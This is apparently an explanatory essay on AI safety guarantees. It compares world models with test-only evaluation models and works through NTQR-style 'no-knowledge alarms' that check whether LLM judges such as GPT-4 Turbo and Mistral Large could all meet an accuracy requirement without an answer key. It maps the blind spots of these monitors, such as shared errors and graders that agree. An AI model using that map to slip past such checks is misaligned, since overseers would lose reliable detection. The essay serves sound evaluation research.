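# Which safety guarantees need a model of the world, and which need only a model of the test

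## What a safety guarantee assumes about the test and about the world

A safety guarantee for an AI system is a statement that the system will meet some requirement, backed by a proof or a stated probability. Every guarantee rests on assumptions. Some describe the world the system works in, such as how traffic moves or how patients respond to a drug. Others describe only a test, such as how many questions it has, which answers are possible, and how the answers must relate to each other. Assumptions about a test are far easier to write down, and some researchers argue that they are enough to verify a good deal about AI behaviour.

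Two graders each mark the same 100 items "yes" or "no", and every item has one right answer. They disagree on 30 items. Exactly one grader is wrong on each of those 30, so the disagreements contain 30 errors. At least one grader therefore made 15 or more errors, and the two cannot both be more than 85% correct. This kind of guarantee is attractive because the same arithmetic applies whether the items are X-rays or tax returns, and whether the graders are doctors or language models.

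The general relation takes one line. Write *a* for the share of items on which the graders agree, *e*₁ and *e*₂ for their error rates, and *e*₁₂ for the share of items that both get wrong. On a yes/no test they agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

*a* = 1 − *e*₁ − *e*₂ + 2*e*₁₂.

*The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) credits this "agreement equation" to the machine-learning researcher Emmanouil Platanios and his co-authors. With *a* = 0.70, the two error rates must add up to 0.30 plus twice the rate of shared errors. That rate cannot be negative, so the sum is at least 0.30.

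### System, environment and the two kinds of model

The *system* is whatever the guarantee is about, such as a chatbot, the controller of a car or, in the example, the two graders. Its *environment* is everything outside it that supplies its inputs when it is in use or that its outputs can affect. A *test* is a finite set of inputs that someone gives the system to judge it, and the *test transcript* is the full record of those inputs and the system's outputs. The transcript in the example holds 100 items and 200 marks, but the argument used only the number of disagreements.

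A *safety specification* states precisely what counts as acceptable. It may concern outputs ("the chatbot never names a dose above a fixed limit") or effects in the world ("no reader is harmed by following the chatbot's advice"). The *verifier* is the procedure that decides, given the models it relies on, whether the system meets the specification.

Those models come in two kinds. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the environment responds to what the system does. An *evaluation model* describes only the test: the number of items, the possible answers, how the items were sampled, and how the answers must relate to each other. In the example, "one hundred items, two possible marks, one right answer each" is a complete evaluation model.

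Engineers who prove properties of software and circuits have long used a model of the environment. In the usual procedure, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) describe it in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, the verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no, typically with a counterexample if the answer is no. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the task as *E*, *M* ⊨ *P*, meaning that system *M* has property *P* in environment *E*. Wing includes *E* to make the assumptions about the environment explicit.

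*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) applies this scheme to advanced AI. It uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches that combine a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or a bound on a probability, that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover every future effect of the system that matters to the specification.

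A model of the world is hard to build. Seshia and colleagues write that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible to define all the variables that a model of the environment should contain, let alone the behaviours of the other drivers. The model can instead allow the environment to do almost anything, but then the verifier reports so many spurious faults that its output becomes useless. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees among its research directions but acknowledges that they "remain challenging to construct".

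### The claim, and what its author concedes

Andrés Corrada-Emmanuel proposes a way around the difficulty with NTQR, a Python library for judging test takers when nobody has the answer key. The letters stand for the numbers of test takers, tests, questions and possible responses, which shows how little information the method needs. On the front page of the documentation, *Logic tools to make your AI safer*, he contrasts his logic with systems that use a world model to make decisions. He writes that world models are hard to define outside simulated worlds, whereas a yes/no test is the same in any domain. He says his logic "requires evaluation models, not world models", and he calls building an evaluation model "trivial".

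It is fair to call a model of the test "trivial". In a yes/no test of 100 items, the number of items whose right answer is "yes" must be a whole number from 0 to 100. A computer can go through all 101 possibilities, but nobody can write such a list for city traffic.

Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) write in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* that verifying a measurement does not settle how to interpret it, and "for that one requires a *world model*". They add that the logic supports no conclusions about past or future tests unless somebody adds assumptions about probability or knowledge of the subject. In the NTQR documentation, Corrada-Emmanuel describes the tradeoff: "We are trading domain verification for test verification." The documentation also states that logic alone cannot validate the test, and that even the test's size needs a justification from the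 application.

The slogan has a weak reading and a strong one. The weak reading is that some true statements about performance on a test need no world model. The example of the two graders shows this, and advocates of world models do not deny it. Dalrymple and colleagues write that without a world model, one can verify only specifications about how inputs relate to outputs, and a count of disagreements concerns outputs. The strong reading is that somebody can verify safe behaviour without a world model. This does not follow from the example, and it is the reading that matters to anyone deciding whether to use a system.

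Corrada-Emmanuel does not assert the strong reading, and he warns that his tools should complement other safety tools rather than stand alone. But his vocabulary makes the two readings easy to confuse. NTQR's *Formal Verification of Unsupervised Evaluations* borrows the term "safety specification" from guaranteed safe AI and remarks that, unlike a programme whose title begins with "Toward", formal verification of yes/no evaluations has "nothing unfinished" about it. Dalrymple and his co-authors use the term for a description of which effects on the world are acceptable, whereas in NTQR it means a minimum grade, or a minimum accuracy on each label. The 2024 paper on the logical alarm uses "better than 50% on each label" as its specification, and calls the choice arbitrary. A grader could meet that standard while passing nearly half of the dangerous items as safe.

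Evaluating the graders is also different from evaluating the system people worry about. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) says that the logic cannot evaluate open-ended work, such as an essay or a plan, but can evaluate judges of that work if they choose from a fixed set of labels. His example is MT-Bench, a benchmark in which a judge reads two chatbot answers and records which is better or that they tie. A guarantee of this kind covers the quality of the judges' labels. Extending it to the effects of the chatbot's answers on readers requires knowing how good labels relate to good effects.

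Dalrymple and colleagues rank approaches to world modelling from Level 0 to Level 5, by how much safety each would give if it succeeded, and the phrase "no world model" appears at both ends. Level 0 approaches still make assumptions about the world, but these are hidden in the training data and in details of the implementation. At Level 5, no such assumptions are needed because the specification holds in every possible world. The 85% bound somewhat resembles Level 5, since it holds in any world where the items have right answers. But inferring from a good test result that a system will behave safely in use, without stating anything about the environment, is a Level 0 approach.

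### Checks that can only find fault

The argument about the two graders is a *one-sided check*, which can prove that something is wrong but never that nothing is. Suppose a hospital requires both graders to be at least 90% correct. On 100 items, two graders who meet that standard make at most 20 errors between them, so they disagree on at most 20 items. If they disagree on 30, at least one of them has failed to meet the standard.

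If the requirement is lowered to 80%, the same 30 disagreements are consistent with both graders meeting it, so the alarm does not go off. Yet both graders could be as bad as 15% correct, if they were both wrong on all 70 items where they agreed and split the other 30 errors evenly. Complete agreement is even less informative. Two graders who agree on all 100 items may both be right every time or both be wrong every time, and counting disagreements cannot rule out either case.

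Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, applies the same reasoning to language models that grade other language models. His alarms have no false positives if each test item has a right answer, but they do not identify which judge has failed. Someone with a doubtful answer key can enter it as another test taker, but if the alarm then goes off, they cannot tell by logic alone whether the key or the judges are at fault. In the 2024 paper, he and his co-authors compare the alarm to a smoke detector, which signals a possible fire but does not indicate its cause or remedy.

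The comparison is apt, except that a smoke detector's maker knows what fires are like and can choose a sensitivity to match. The purely logical alarm misses every failure that the graders share, and counting gives no estimate of how common such failures are. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend ensembles large enough that a few members are more likely to fail than all of them at once. This is sensible engineering advice, but it depends on an assumption about how graders go wrong. If they all learned from similar data, that assumption may well be false, and counting their disagreements would not correct it.

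A one-sided check that raises no alarm therefore establishes less than a proof. When the verifier described by Seshia and colleagues returns "yes", the system satisfies the property in the modelled environment, and some tools attach a certificate that others can inspect. When a one-sided check finds nothing, it shows only that the transcript is compatible with the requirement. Corrada-Emmanuel makes a corresponding distinction in logic between *consistency*, which one can check without an answer key, and *soundness*, which one cannot.

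### Three questions to put to a guarantee

Guarantees differ so much in form that it helps to compare them by asking what must be true for each one to hold, what exactly it concludes, and which inputs that conclusion covers.

The guarantee for the two graders depends mainly on every item having a right answer. That may not be true of MT-Bench, where the human experts agree with one another only about 80% of the time. Some of them may be mistaken, or there may be no fact about which answer is better for some pairs of chatbot answers, in which case "85% correct" has no meaning. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that his alarm shows that no answer key would let all the graders meet the requirement, but cannot show that a key exists. The verifier's own software must also work, as it must for any verifier that runs on a computer. On the page about checking his library, NTQR, he calls the present state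 of that work "patchy" and the problem of who judges the judges "inescapable".

A guarantee often establishes less than its title suggests. *Containment Verification* (2026), subtitled *AI Safety Guarantees Independent of Alignment*, offers proofs about the software boundary through which an AI agent acts. Its central safety theorem concerns a mathematical state machine, not the running Python program, and the state machine leaves out timing, concurrency and hardware behaviour. The proofs cover only properties expressible in terms of the agent's typed actions, the modelled events at the boundary and the state of the system. A specification can pass every formal check and still leave the behaviour that matters at run time unmonitored, so the paper calls for a further test that each safety statement applies to at least one reachable case. The theorem still has value, but it does not establish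 the broader claim that "the agent is contained".

The 85% bound covers only the 100 items on the test, whereas a conventional software proof can hold for all values of an integer or all possible runs of a program. Wing points out that learned systems fit neither pattern, because nobody expects an image classifier to work on arbitrary data. The proof should cover only the kinds of data that will actually occur in the world, and somebody has to specify those kinds in advance. She asks how anyone can trust that specification, since it may rest on the same assumptions used to build the classifier. Statistical checks can help, as can starting from a specification small enough to inspect by hand.

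The environment may also change because the system is in it. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that drives a million miles without the test driver having to intervene. This record supports an estimate of the failure rate for as long as the car operates in the same conditions. But once human drivers get used to such cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and the car will then meet situations that were rare or absent during the test.

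## Counting possible scores when there is no answer key

The two graders' 30 disagreements on 100 items were enough to put an upper limit on their accuracy. Corrada-Emmanuel's *logic of unsupervised evaluation* extends that argument to any number of graders and any fixed set of labels. "Unsupervised" means that nobody has the answer key. The method starts with every score the graders could possibly have and removes those that their answers rule out.

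### One grader and ten items

Suppose a grader labels ten items, each of which is really an "a" or a "b". An *evaluation* consists of three numbers: how many items are really "a", how many of those the grader got right, and how many of the "b" items the grader got right. If there are 7 "a" items and 3 "b" items, the grader could have got 0 to 7 of the "a" items right and 0 to 3 of the "b" items right, which makes 8 × 4 = 32 possible evaluations. Adding up these products for every possible number of "a" items, from 0 to 10, gives 286. For a test of *n* items, Corrada-Emmanuel gives the total as (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)(*n* + 3)/6.

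Now the grader hands in 4 "a" answers and 6 "b" answers. Nobody can be right about "a" more often than they answered "a", so the grader has at most 4 correct "a" answers and at most 6 correct "b" answers. These inequalities leave 210 evaluations. (One passage of the paper prints 285 and 235 in place of 286 and 210, which are slips.)

An equation then removes most of the rest. The items that are really "a" fall into two groups: those the grader correctly called "a" and those the grader wrongly called "b". Write *k* for the number of "a" items in the key, *x* for the number of correct "a" answers and *y* for the number of correct "b" answers. The grader gave 6 "b" answers, of which 6 − *y* were wrong, so

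*k* = *x* + (6 − *y*).

Corrada-Emmanuel works through an evaluation with 3 correct "a" answers, 1 correct "b" answer and 7 "a" items in the key. These numbers satisfy the inequalities but fail here. Since only one "b" answer is correct, the other five items the grader called "b" were really "a". Adding the 3 correct "a" answers gives 8 "a" items, but the key has only 7.

The equation leaves 35 possible evaluations. Between 0 and 4 of the 4 "a" answers can be correct, which gives 5 possible values. The number of correct "b" answers can take 7 values. These two numbers determine the key's label counts through the equation, so each of the 5 × 7 = 35 combinations gives exactly one evaluation.

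Corrada-Emmanuel calls equations of this kind *axioms*, though he proves them in an appendix by writing each total as a sum of right and wrong answers and cancelling terms. They hold for every finite test in which each item has one right label. A test with *R* labels has *R* such equations, one of which always follows from the others. Together they shrink the list of possible evaluations by a factor that grows roughly as *n* to the power *R* − 1. With three labels and 25 items, for example, a single grader has 13,884,156 possible evaluations. If the grader used the labels 5, 10 and 10 times, 91,476 remain.

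The 35 evaluations of the ten-item test that remain after these reductions include every total score from 0 to 10 correct, so we can't tell how good a grader is from that grader's answers alone. The equation relates the grader's score to the contents of the key. If the key has 7 "a" items, a grader who answered "a" only 4 times has made at least 3 mistakes. All the graders share one key because they took the same test, and a key that fits one grader may be impossible for another.

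### From possible scores to an alarm

The *no-knowledge alarm* uses this link. The user first sets a requirement, such as "more than 50% correct on each label". The procedure then takes one possible set of label counts for the key, say 5 "a" items and 5 "b" items, and checks whether every grader could have met the requirement with those counts. It repeats this check for every possible set of counts. If at least one set allows all the graders to meet the requirement, the alarm stays silent. If none does, the alarm sounds, because at least one grader has failed the requirement whatever the true key is.

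NTQR's *Logical Alarms for Misaligned Classifiers* runs the procedure on a ten-item test in which one grader answers "a" 8 times and "b" twice, while the other answers "a" twice and "b" 8 times. The grader with two "a" answers can be right about at most two "a" items. For two to be more than half of the "a" items, the key can have at most 3 of them. The other grader gave only two "b" answers, so by the same reasoning the key can have at most 3 "b" items. But the test has ten items, so no key satisfies both limits, and the software reports a failure at all 11 possible keys. In another run, the graders answer "a" 2 and 3 times. Keys with 0, 1, 2 or 3 "a" items work for both graders, so the alarm does not go off.

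For two labels and a 50% requirement, the rule has a simple exact form. Let *n* be an even number of items, and let *H* and *L* be the higher and the lower of the two graders' "a" counts. The grader with *L* "a" answers can be right on more than half of the "a" items only if *k* < 2*L*. The grader with *H* "a" answers gave *n* − *H* "b" answers, and can be right on more than half of the "b" items only if *n* − *k* < 2(*n* − *H*), which is the same as *k* > 2*H* − *n*. A key that suits both graders must therefore satisfy

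2*H* − *n* < *k* < 2*L*.

Both ends of this range are even numbers, so a whole number fits strictly between them exactly when they are at least 2 apart. That happens when *H* − *L* is at most *n*/2 − 1. The alarm therefore sounds exactly when the graders' "a" counts differ by at least half the test. On ten items, counts of 7 and 3 pass, because a key with five items of each kind suits both graders, while counts of 7 and 2 set off the alarm. (If a key has no "a" items, the requirement on "a" makes no demand. The software follows this convention, and the rule holds in those cases too.)

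A shortcut covers other requirements and any number of labels. It starts with the fewest times any grader used each label. The sum of these counts, divided by the size of the test, is a ceiling, and no key can put every grader above it on every label. To get more than a share *t* of a label's items right, a grader must have used that label more than *t* times the number of items that have it in the key. This applies even to the grader who used the label least, so adding up over the labels gives the ceiling. For the graders with 8 and 2 "a" answers, the smallest counts are 2 and 2, so the ceiling is 4/10, or 40%.

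The outcome also depends on whether the requirement applies to each label or to the test as a whole. The same two graders could both be 70% correct overall. If the key had five items of each kind, each grader would get all five items of their favoured label right and two of the other five. In the NTQR documentation, Corrada-Emmanuel recommends a requirement on each label when the labels have a fixed meaning, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". For a multiple-choice exam he recommends a total grade, since answer "a" to one question is unrelated to answer "a" to the next. An alarm set for one purpose can be useless for the other, and one cannot tell from the counts which purpose the user has.

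### A trial on three language models

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues tested the alarm on three language models, Claude Haiku, Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo. Each graded 281 answers that a fourth model, PaLM 2, had given to multistep arithmetic problems, marking each answer "correct" or "incorrect". Claude Haiku marked 146 answers "incorrect", Mistral Large 27 and GPT-4 Turbo 234.

On a test with an odd number of items, the same derivation gives a critical difference of (*n* − 1)/2, which is 140 here. Mistral Large and GPT-4 Turbo differ by 207, which triggers the alarm. The shortcut shows that no answer key could put both of them above 74/281, or about 26%, on both labels. The other two pairs differ by 119 and 88, so they do not trigger it.

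The researchers had an answer key for these problems, so we can see what the alarm caught. PaLM 2 got 237 of the 281 problems wrong.

| Grader | Wrong answers it marked "incorrect" | Right answers it marked "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 136 of 237 (57%) | 34 of 44 (77%) |
| Mistral Large | 26 of 237 (11%) | 43 of 44 (98%) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 211 of 237 (89%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |

The alarm was right about the pair it flagged, since both graders had failed. But the same data show that it can miss a large failure. Mistral Large passed 211 of 237 wrong answers, yet a user who had paired it with Claude Haiku alone would have gotten no alarm. Mistral Large was caught because the other grader in the flagged pair was also faulty, with the opposite bias.

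A larger panel helps, but it does not guarantee that the alarm will sound. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests in the NTQR documentation that with three classifiers the alarm will sound as long as one of them is behaving correctly, but this is too strong. Suppose an answer key has five "a" items and five "b" items, one classifier is perfect, and the other two are wrong on every item. All three answer "a" five times, so their totals are identical and the alarm does not sound.

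The alarm is more sensitive when the user knows something about the key, because NTQR lets the user restrict the keys that the procedure tries. In the run where the graders answered "a" 2 and 3 times out of ten, only keys with three or fewer "a" items passed, so the alarm sounds if the user knows that at least four items are "a". If the user knows this from how the test was assembled, the argument is still about the test alone. But if the user infers it from how common a disease is among the scanned patients, the guarantee also depends on a fact about the world.

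The same calculation also works in reverse. Someone who is confident that both graders meet the requirement can conclude that the test contains at most three "a" items. The counts then measure how common the label is and no longer test the graders.

### What question-by-question counts add

Label totals don't show which items received which label. Suppose two graders each answer "a" five times and "b" five times on a ten-item test. Their totals cannot set off the alarm at any requirement below 100%, because if the key also has five of each label, both graders could be right on every item. But if the record also shows that they disagreed on all ten items, exactly one of them is right on each. Their shares of correct answers on any label then add up to 100%, so they cannot both exceed 50%.

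The general point fits in one inequality. An "a" item yields two correct answers only if both graders called it "a". If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the graders' correct "a" answers, *k* is the number of "a" items and *m* is the number of items that both called "a", then

*x*₁ + *x*₂ ≤ *k* + *m*.

In the example *m* is zero, so at most one grader can be right on more than half of the "a" items. Corrada-Emmanuel's pair axioms are exact equations that also include the number of items both graders got wrong. Pair counts can only narrow the set of evaluations that the label totals allow, and counts for groups of three can narrow it further. The alarm class that NTQR documents compares only totals, so it would miss the two graders who disagreed on everything. Its documentation leaves comparisons by question to future classes.

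The list is much longer for the fuller record. NTQR's *The Possible and Consistent Evaluation Sets* uses three simulated graders, three labels and 20 items. Together, the graders can respond to an item in 27 ways. If the key has label counts of 6, 8 and 6, there are about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ possible evaluations. Across all possible label counts, there are about 5 × 10²⁰. Only 12 of the 27 response patterns occurred in the simulated test. By the reasoning that gave 35 for a single grader, a pattern that occurred *c* times can be divided among the three true labels in (*c* + 1)(*c* + 2)/2 ways. Multiplying these counts for the 12 patterns leaves about 71 million evaluations.

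An alarm can run without listing all of these, because it depends only on whether any acceptable evaluation exists. On the front page of NTQR, Corrada-Emmanuel describes a coming version that treats this check as a linear programming problem (optimisation under linear constraints) and solves it in less than a second.

Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues also suggest that the equations might expose fabricated results, since invented counts of agreements and disagreements might not be possible in any real test. This cannot work for a plain table of how often each pattern of answers occurred, because any non-negative whole numbers that add up to the size of the test could be genuine. Any answer key could lie behind any set of answers, so the equations limit only which scores can go with those answers. Fabricated results would show up only if they contradicted some other record, such as separately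 reported totals.

### The MT-Bench example, recalculated

Corrada-Emmanuel's main illustration uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark of paired chatbot answers. Grader 1 chose "a" 5 times, "b" 10 times and "tie" 10 times. Grader 2 chose "a" 4 times, "b" 18 times and "tie" 3 times. One grader was GPT-4 and the other was a vote among the benchmark's creators, but he identifies them the opposite way around in his two 2025 papers.

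A key for 25 items with three labels can have 351 different sets of label counts. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that under none of them could both graders be more than about 46% correct on every label, so an alarm set at 50% would sound. The shortcut gives a much higher upper limit of 68%, because the smallest counts, 4, 10 and 3, add up to 17 of the 25 items. An upper limit does not by itself refute the 46% figure, which would require a key under which both graders do better.

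The published counts of how the two graders' answers paired up are enough to build one. Both graders chose "a" on 3 items, "b" on 10 and "tie" on 3. On 2 items, grader 1 chose "a" and grader 2 chose "b". On the other 7, grader 1 chose "tie", while grader 2 chose "a" on 1 and "b" on 6. The table assigns a right answer to each of the 25 items, splitting the last group of 6 into 5 and 1.

| Grader 1 chose | Grader 2 chose | Items | Right answer in this key | Who is right |
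|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | a | both |
| a | b | 2 | a | grader 1 |
| tie | a | 1 | a | grader 2 |
| b | b | 10 | b | both |
| tie | b | 5 | b | grader 2 |
| tie | b | 1 | tie | grader 1 |
| tie | tie | 3 | tie | both |

This key has 6 "a" items, 15 "b" items and 4 ties. Counting down the last column gives the scores:

| | "a" items | "b" items | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 5/6 | 10/15 | 4/4 |
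| Grader 2 | 4/6 | 15/15 | 3/4 |

The lowest of the six scores is two-thirds. Both graders could therefore be well above 46% on every label, so the published claim is wrong.

Two-thirds is also the highest accuracy that both graders can reach on every label. For both to exceed it, the answer key would need fewer than 6 "a" items, fewer than 15 "b" items and fewer than 4.5 ties. That allows at most 5 + 14 + 4 = 23 items, but the test has 25. The alarm should therefore sound only when the requirement is stricter than two-thirds.

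At the 50% setting, a key passes if it has fewer than 8 "a" items, fewer than 20 "b" items and fewer than 6 ties. Each limit is twice the smallest count any grader gave for that label. Of the 351 possible sets of label counts, 27 pass. The same rule reproduces the results of NTQR's own three-label runs. For example, when one grader uses the three labels 5, 3 and 2 times on a ten-item test and another uses them 2, 3 and 5 times, NTQR passes 3 of the 66 possible keys, and the rule passes the same three.

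The data contain a further discrepancy. One of the papers lists all 25 comparisons with each grader's marks, and there grader 2 chose "a" 5 times, "b" 18 times and "tie" twice. These totals alone would still allow both graders to reach two-thirds, but only under a key with 7 "a" items, 15 "b" items and 3 ties, and only if grader 1 were right in all ten "b" answers and grader 2 in all five "a" answers. They cannot both be, because the list includes one comparison that grader 1 called "b" and grader 2 called "a". Here the pair counts do lower the ceiling, to 62.5%, which the graders can jointly reach under a key with 6 "a" items, 16 "b" items and 3 ties. Whichever version of the marks is correct, an alarm set at 50% should not go off.

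Corrada-Emmanuel does not appear to have corrected the figure, and NTQR's pages on its alarms and on checking the library do not mention the example. The mistake is only in the worked example, since the equations hold and give two-thirds when applied correctly. But it matters for the promise of no false positives, because an alarm that misses even one acceptable key in its search can go off falsely. Corrada-Emmanuel's NTQR documentation lists completeness, which means never missing an acceptable key, among the properties his software must have. For the evaluations consistent with observed answers, he can check completeness directly only in extreme cases, such as a key in which 99 of 100 items have the same label. In other cases, he has to compare one part of the software with another.

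A silent alarm would not have shown that the graders were good. Corrada-Emmanuel also compared them with a majority vote of human experts, which chose "a" 4 times, "b" 14 times and "tie" 7 times. He reports that grader 2 was right on only about 14% of the ties, but his list of the individual comparisons shows none right out of seven. If the experts' vote is the answer key, grader 2 fell far short of the 50% requirement. The correctly calculated alarm still does not go off, because both graders would have met the requirement under some other possible key.

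### What the alarm leaves open

The alarm never goes off when graders agree, and on a two-label test, counting cannot confirm that a grader is good. Reversing every answer in the key would turn a grader who was 90% correct into one who is 10% correct, without changing any grader's marks. Those marks are equally consistent with both keys, so without outside information, no number of graders or items can show that any grader is better than a coin toss.

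People often treat agreement as evidence of quality. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) evaluated 21 AI judges from nine providers on MT-Bench and two other benchmarks. It reports that people usually validate judges by how often their verdicts match exactly, which doesn't correct for chance and overstates how well judges can tell good answers from bad. In the 25 comparisons, the two graders agreed on 16, or 64%. If each had kept the same label totals but assigned the labels at random, they would still have agreed on about 9.

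When the alarm sounds, it does not show which grader failed. In the earlier example, one grader answered "a" to 8 of the ten items and the other to 2. If the key has 8 "a" items, the first grader may be perfect and the second has failed. If it has 2, the second may be perfect and the first has failed. If it has 5, both have failed the 50% requirement. All three cases produce the same counts. To tell them apart, someone must look up the right answers to some of the items or assume something about how the graders' mistakes are related. Such an assumption can make it possible to estimate each grader's accuracy from the counts.

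In their smoke-detector comparison, Corrada-Emmanuel and his co-authors call the alarm's setting an engineering decision that depends on the application. The calculation shows which requirements the graders cannot all have met, but not whether 50%, 67% or 95% is the right requirement for reading X-rays.

The alarm cannot show that a valid answer key exists. Corrada-Emmanuel therefore proposes that researchers who build keys from the votes of disagreeing experts report the highest accuracy that all the experts could have had. They would state that the key is "logically consistent with them being x% or more correct on all the labels". This would be more informative than an agreement rate alone.

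But *x* is the most that anyone could claim for the weakest expert, and the proposed wording is easy to misread as an assurance that the experts are at least that good. The experts' votes will also produce a value of *x* even if some items have no right answer, and no one could detect the problem from that value.

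## Estimating accuracy by assuming independent mistakes

To estimate each grader's accuracy from counts, people usually assume that the graders make mistakes independently. Under this assumption, one grader getting an item wrong doesn't change the probability that another grader also gets it wrong.

The simplest case is a yes/no test on which each grader is equally accurate on both labels. If one grader is right with probability *p* and another with probability *q*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong. Their agreement rate is *a* = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which rearranges to

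2*a* − 1 = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

The quantity 2*p* − 1 is the grader's margin over guessing. It is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect grader.

At least three graders are needed, because two give only one equation for two unknowns, while three give three equations for three unknowns. Suppose the first and second graders agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%. The products of their margins are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.64, the square of the first grader's margin. That margin is therefore 0.8, which makes the first grader 90% accurate. The same method gives 80% for the second grader and 70% for the third.

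But −0.8 is also a square root of 0.64. If the first margin is negative, the other two must be negative as well, and the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. Both solutions give the same agreement rates, so choosing between them requires knowing from outside the test that the graders are better than chance.

On short tests, small changes in agreement can also change the estimates a lot. If the test has 100 items and the second and third graders agree on 58 instead of 62, the first grader's estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 99%. If they agree on 57, it becomes 102%, which is impossible. Chance alone can easily change an agreement count by four or five items.

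### When graders are better on one label than the other

Most graders are not equally accurate on both labels. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene addressed this by estimating doctors' error rates from the doctors' own judgements of patients. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2023) traces the modern literature to their paper. Dawid and Skene used expectation maximisation. The procedure starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and estimates how often each grader would be wrong if that guess were right. It then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The method relies on independence when it combines the graders' answers on an item, because it multiplies their probabilities as if each answer were separate evidence.

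With three graders and two labels, one can also solve the problem directly. Let *s* be the share of "a" items. A grader's margin, *d*, is now the accuracy on "a" items plus the accuracy on "b" items, minus 1. For the first two graders, let *c*₁₂ be the share of items that both call "a", minus the product of the shares that each calls "a". If their mistakes are independent within each label, then

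*c*₁₂ = *s*(1 − *s*)*d*₁*d*₂.

The three pairs of graders give three equations of this kind, but there are four unknowns. The remaining equation comes from all three graders' answers together. Count each "a" answer as 1 and each "b" answer as 0, subtract each grader's average, multiply the three differences for each item, and let *t* be the average of these products. Under the same assumption,

*t* = *s*(1 − *s*)(1 − 2*s*)*d*₁*d*₂*d*₃.

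Dividing *t*² by *c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃ cancels the margins:

*t*² / (*c*₁₂*c*₁₃*c*₂₃) = (1 − 2*s*)² / (*s*(1 − *s*)).

Everything on the left comes from the test transcript, and *s* is the only unknown on the right. Replacing *s* with 1 − *s* leaves the right side unchanged, so there are again two solutions. Each solution determines every grader's accuracy on each label.

Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, obtains an equivalent result with computer algebra and calls the method *algebraic evaluation*. It uses only the number of times each of the eight possible combinations of three graders' answers occurs. To choose between the solutions, he takes the one with the larger sum of accuracies. This assumes that the graders' margins have a positive sum, which is weaker than assuming that every grader is good. Medical statisticians already had a formula of this kind. *Insights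 into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) derives one for three diagnostic tests, with the caveat that the estimates "clearly have no basis" when independence fails.

### The census experiment

Corrada-Emmanuel tried his method on records from the US Census Bureau's 2018 American Community Survey. Small neural networks labelled each person as employed or not employed. To keep their mistakes independent, he trained each network on different records and gave it a different set of three personal characteristics. One of his tests has 20,000 records, including 2,000 for people who were not employed.

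On 1,813 of these records, the first network answered "employed" and the other two "not employed". A majority vote labels all 1,813 people as not employed. Algebraic evaluation estimated that 416 of them were not employed and 1,397 were employed. The true numbers were 415 and 1,398.

That is the best of the eight rows in Corrada-Emmanuel's table. Where all three networks answered "employed", the method estimated that 88 people were not employed, but the true number was 135. Still, adding up the rows gives good estimates of each network's accuracy, whereas treating the majority vote as the answer key makes the second and third networks look much more accurate than they were.

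| Network and true label | Actual accuracy | Algebraic estimate | Estimate from majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, not employed | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| First, employed | 90% | 89% | 93% |
| Second, not employed | 60% | 61% | 82% |
| Second, employed | 70% | 70% | 78% |
| Third, not employed | 69% | 75% | 85% |
| Third, employed | 71% | 71% | 78% |

The estimates also help with labelling the records. If each answer pattern gets the label that is more likely under the algebraic method's estimates, 1,720 of the 20,000 labels are wrong. Majority voting gets 3,003 wrong, more than the 2,000 errors from labelling everybody employed. It does badly because so few people in this test were not employed that two weak votes for "not employed" are poor evidence.

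The experiment fairly demonstrates that the method works when its assumption nearly holds. Corrada-Emmanuel measures dependence between two graders by taking the share of a label's items that both got right and subtracting the product of their accuracies on that label. He reports values of about 0.02, compared with the 0.24 that two identical graders with 60% accuracy would score. In the test above, the values are at most 0.009. Such low dependence matters because the signal is small too. For the first two networks, *c*₁₂ should be about 0.011, and a dependence of 0.02 on both labels would have nearly tripled it.

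### Two meanings of independence

Besides the agreement equation, Platanios and his co-authors offered a solution for independent graders, which assumes that the rate at which two graders are both wrong equals the product of their overall error rates, *e*₁₂ = *e*₁*e*₂. This assumption leads to the same calculation as the example with 74%, 66% and 62%. Corrada-Emmanuel objects that independence within each label does not imply this equation.

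Suppose half the items are "a" and half are "b", and three graders are each wrong on 10% of "a" items and 50% of "b" items. Within each label, their mistakes are independent. Each grader's overall error rate is 30%, so the product rule predicts that any two of them are both wrong on 9% of items. But they are both wrong on 1% of "a" items and 25% of "b" items, which averages to 13%. They share more mistakes than the rule predicts because they are all wrong more often on "b" items. The Platanios formula then estimates their accuracy at about 78%, but their actual accuracy is 70%.

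The objection is correct, but Corrada-Emmanuel goes too far when he calls the product rule "an impossible factorization". The gap between the true shared error rate and the product is *s*(1 − *s*)*d*₁*d*₂, where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between each grader's error rates on the two labels. The gap is zero whenever either grader is equally accurate on both labels. Platanios and his co-authors solved the problem under a different independence assumption, which fits fewer real graders.

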